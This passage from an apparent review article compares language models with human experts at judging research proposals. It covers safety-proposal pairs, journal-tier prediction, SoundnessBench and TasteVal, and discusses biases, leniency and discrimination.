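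The true margin of error is wider than 10 points because the pairs overlap. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a judge who misreads one of them can get up to ten pairs wrong. On the 52 pairs without these four, Fable 5 scored 62% and the experts about 70%, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 56% to 40%.

The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. Under the main prompt, the models predicted one researcher's verdict. When they gave their own judgement under a second prompt, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%. The test therefore can't rank the models reliably.

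Newer models did not clearly do better than older ones. Claude Opus 5, the newest of the 19 (July 2026), scored 51%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest (October 2025), scored 56%. With so few pairs, that difference could be due to chance.

The experts had an advantage over the models because they had a partner who could point out a misreading. The 77% therefore applies to researchers who had discussed the proposals, and a researcher working alone might score lower. The 53% agreement before discussion is not a fair figure for a researcher working alone either, because it includes many pairs that nobody found clear.

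### Order, the question and novelty

Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities, as position bias would predict. Qwen3.7-Max was the most sensitive, with an average change of 25 percentage points. But its probabilities also changed by 16 points when it saw the same pair again in the same order, so a good part of the change was noise. Fable 5's probabilities changed by 4 points in both tests. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though averaging over both orders should have cancelled a simple preference for one position.

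A more unusual bias appeared when both proposals answered the same question. The instructions told judges to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, because every proposal did so adequately. But the models' explanations relied mainly on this criterion in 42% of such cases, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions.

| Judge | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question, shown (18 pairs) | Same question, hidden |
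|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Other researchers | 76% | 82% | – |

Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models by 17 points, to about 47%. Removing the bias brought the models back to chance but produced no evidence of skill. With 18 pairs, the margin of error is 23 points, so the test could have missed a moderate amount of skill.

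The models may also have had the right information but weighed it badly. Baig and colleagues asked five of them to judge separately which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models' novelty ratings correlated with the experts' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own overall verdicts. Those verdicts correlated with the models' importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83), which predicted the experts' preferences poorly. A developer might therefore get closer to the experts' preferences by asking a model which proposal is more novel, at least when the experts value novelty as much as these did.

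### Learning from journals' decisions

A fine-tuned model can learn what a field values from examples, instead of having to guess like a general-purpose model. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) took these examples from publication records. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four prestige tiers and reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theory. The pitches left out the methods, results, authors and journal. They fine-tuned models to predict the tier from the pitch alone, using 4,479 examples in management and between 2,094 and 5,593 in each of the other fields. All test articles appeared after June 2025, and none was in the training data.

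In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members also judged the pitches, as did 174 junior researchers. Each tier supplied 30 of the 120 test pitches, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Judge in management | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, individually | 36.2% |
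| Average of 11 frontier models | 31.1% |

The experts' vote produced a winner on only 89 pitches, because each pitch had about three expert ratings and many votes were tied. The fine-tuned model's 17.6-point lead is still too large to be sampling error. In the other seven fields, the best models scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

The frontier models scored low partly because of how they used the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 models never chose the lowest tier. A judge can order pitches well and still score low on this test if, in the scoring model, its leniency is wrong or its slope is too shallow.

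A second test avoided the tiers by asking models which of two pitches came from the better journal. GPT-5.2 was right on 78.7% of 300 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 77.3% and the older GPT-4.1 on 76.0%. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1 to 84.3%. By the formula for ordering two items, this is a gain of about 40% in slope relative to noise, so the training did improve the model's ability to tell the pitches apart. But the gap between frontier and fine-tuned models is much smaller here than the 28 points in the table. The general-purpose models mostly lacked knowledge of where the field draws the lines between tiers.

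The same may be true of the experts. Their agreement on exact tiers was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.05, but it was 0.31 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. They seem to have roughly agreed on the order but drawn the boundaries between tiers in different places. The experts did not take the test with pairs, so it is unclear how much of the model's advantage would remain on that test. They also had no set of 4,479 labelled pitches to learn from, and editors normally judge whole papers.

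Seniority, confidence and familiarity with a pitch's topic did not predict the management experts' accuracy. Among the safety researchers, by contrast, agreement rose when Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements. But most of that rise came after discussion, and the management experts worked alone.

The fine-tuned models' confidence was more informative. On the tenth of pitches they were most confident about, they were right 94.6% of the time, averaged over the eight fields. An editor could accept those verdicts and refer the other pitches to people, but in management the human evaluators matched the journal tiers less often than the models did. Referring pitches to people makes sense only if their judgement is better than this comparison suggests, which depends on whether a journal's tier measures the quality of an idea.

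### Quality, topic or style

Gong and colleagues treat the tier as a sign of how a field evaluates work, and do not claim that it measures true quality. A journal's decision depends on the methods and results as well as the idea, and on where the authors submitted the paper. Reviewers are also unreliable. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies in which agreement between reviewers of the same work had a kappa of only 0.17. Even a perfect judge of ideas should often get a paper's tier wrong if the tier depends on unreliable reviews of evidence that the pitch leaves out.

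This makes the 85.5% in psychology suspiciously high for a pure measure of quality. One possible explanation is that journals in different tiers publish different topics. A model could then learn that a certain kind of memory experiment usually appears in the second tier, without learning which ones are good.

Gong and colleagues argue that the models do not rely on surface cues, since the models scored close to chance before fine-tuning. This is weak evidence, because a model may be able to identify a pitch as being about memory before fine-tuning, but only learn to link that topic to the tier that publishes such work during fine-tuning.

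Gong and colleagues provide better evidence about style by cutting the management pitches to brief statements of the idea, without much of the theoretical framing or the language about the paper's contribution. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so the model did not depend mainly on that language. GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, had been slightly more accurate on the full pitches but fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, close to chance. The short statements still reveal the topic, so neither model had to judge the idea itself. Comparing pitches from different tiers on the same narrow topic would test whether the models can judge ideas without relying on topic.

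Standards also change over time. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new management pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The model trained on older articles placed about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards. Its training set was also a quarter smaller, which may explain part of the difference in scores.

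Reasoning did not help on this task. A model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before naming the tier reached 40.3% accuracy in management, below every model trained directly on the labels. Across the eight fields, GPT-5.5 was slightly less accurate with extensive reasoning (31.2%) than without it (32.3%). This is understandable if much of the task is knowing a field's habits, since a judge can't work out by reasoning where journals set their thresholds.

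### Management-trained models in other fields

Gong and colleagues also tested how well four management-trained models judged pitches from the other seven fields, such as sociology and economics, without further training. The larger model was more accurate in these fields, although all four had been about equally accurate in management. The pattern was the same for the shortened pitches.

Testing models in only one field can therefore hide differences in how well they judge work in other fields. A developer who chose among these models by their management scores would pick Qwen3-4B, which scored best by a small margin, but it might judge sociology proposals worse than the others would. Gong and colleagues treat the cross-field test as exploratory and base their claims about the other fields on models trained in each one. Training a separate judge costs about $10 per field for GPT-4.1-nano,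 so a funder with past decisions to train on has little reason to use a management model for sociology proposals, though a new field such as AI safety has far fewer past decisions.

### Lenient judges of machine-learning proposals

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a badly designed study before anyone runs it. Ho and colleagues extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results, from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. ICLR's reviewers had scored each paper's soundness. Ho and colleagues kept papers on which the reviewers largely agreed and dropped those with middling scores, which left 641 sound proposals and 458 weak ones.

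With a standard prompt, 12 models approved on average 74.0% of the weak proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. With a harsher prompt to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of the weak proposals and 36.2% of the sound ones.

The bell-curve measure from the panel records shows whether the models' ability to tell sound proposals from weak ones changed along with the threshold. Calculated from the average approval rates for sound and weak proposals, the measure falls from 0.75 to 0.49. Averaging models with very different thresholds can distort this result, so it is safer to calculate the measure separately for each model.

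| Model | Standard prompt: weak / sound approved | Discrimination | Harsh prompt: weak / sound approved | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% / 99% | 0.5 | 61% / 76% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% / 98% | 1.2 | 24% / 60% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% / 95% | 1.3 | 6% / 19% | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% / 97% | 1.3 | 28% / 66% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 75% | 1.0 | 0% / 0% | – |

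The harsh prompt changed the threshold without making any model clearly better at telling sound proposals from weak ones. Among the ten models that approved enough proposals under both prompts for the calculation, discrimination fell by about 0.2 to 0.6 for seven and hardly changed for three. GPT-5.4 rejected everything, which made it useless as a filter. The harsh prompt may still suit a laboratory that can run very few experiments, because a moderately discriminating judge with a strict threshold wastes less computing time.

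A larger model can be both more lenient and better at distinguishing sound proposals from weak ones. Within the Qwen3.5 family, a model with 35 billion parameters approved 81% of weak proposals and 93% of sound ones, while one with 2 billion approved 69% and 72%. The larger model's discrimination was therefore about 0.6, and the smaller model's only 0.1. Based on the weak proposals alone, the larger model would seem to be the worse judge.

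The models detected glaring faults. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. It has trouble with subtler flaws, and access to the literature didn't solve this. Even with a high pass mark, a system that looked up related papers before scoring approved 66% of weak proposals and only 73% of sound ones.

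### Human specialists with the same proposals

The conference reviewers had read the full papers, so some of their verdicts may reflect results that the models were not given. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Each proposal went to one researcher who knew the relevant area.

The rates that Ho and colleagues report imply that these specialists called 86 proposals sound, compared with 119 based on the conference scores. The two sets of labels agreed on 260 of the 327 proposals, which gives a kappa of 0.53. The models approved about 65% of weak proposals on average with either set, but they recognised 91% of sound proposals under the specialists' labels and 84% under the conference scores. Some of the models' apparent errors about sound proposals therefore arose because the models judged them without seeing the results.

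Specialists and general-purpose models were both judged against the conference scores. The specialists approved 58% of the sound proposals and 8% of the weak ones, a discrimination of 1.6. On the same 327 proposals, with the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 1.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 1.1, and the other ten models scored between about 0 and 0.9. The difference between the specialists and Opus 4.6 could be due to chance, but most of the models were clearly worse than the specialists.

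The comparison may favour the specialists because they belong to the same profession as the conference reviewers. Shared conventions could raise their agreement, as with dermatopathologists judged against a panel of dermatopathologists. The models also date from early 2026 or earlier. Still, the specialists had the same text as the models. They differed from the models in discrimination as well as threshold, so a stricter prompt would not have closed the gap for most models.

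### Experiments scored by their results

When an experiment can be run, its results can be used to judge a research idea instead of opinions or journal tiers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model or expert designed each experiment, the same AI coder ran it, and the results informed the next design. Separating the roles kept a model's programming skill from affecting the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful chip.

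The main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

for the same score. A multiplier of 2 means that the model got there in half the time. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about one thirtieth of the cost. The multipliers of leading models have doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

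This success seems to contradict the poor results on safety proposals, where Claude Opus 5 scored 51%. On four of the eight research problems, its multiplier was 1.12, about level with the experts. This may be because a researcher who designs a poor experiment sees the score and can try something else, whereas a judge of proposals gives one verdict and gets no feedback. Another possible reason is that the experimental score is a measured result, while the safety proposals are judged only against another person's preference.

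Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much feedback matters by hiding the scoring method and the scores on those four problems. Opus 5's multiplier fell to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. This figure probably understates the model's ability, because the experts it was compared with had seen their scores. The model usually built its own test from public data, which suggests that it can partly replace a missing answer key when the goal is measurable.

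Human experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest ones first repeated an experiment to see how much its score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake a lucky run for a good idea.

In another part of the study, models predicted an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments. This is similar to judging a proposal, except that the prediction can be checked against the actual result. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change between successive scores. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and chance variation alone would give at least 0.21. The best models' errors were about halfway between these values, so the models could predict part of an experiment's outcome.

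All of this takes the research problem as given. Choosing a problem may be harder for AI systems than designing a study of it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of a field but were far behind in choosing concrete approaches. The test counts a proposal as a miss if nobody else thought of it, even if it is a good one.
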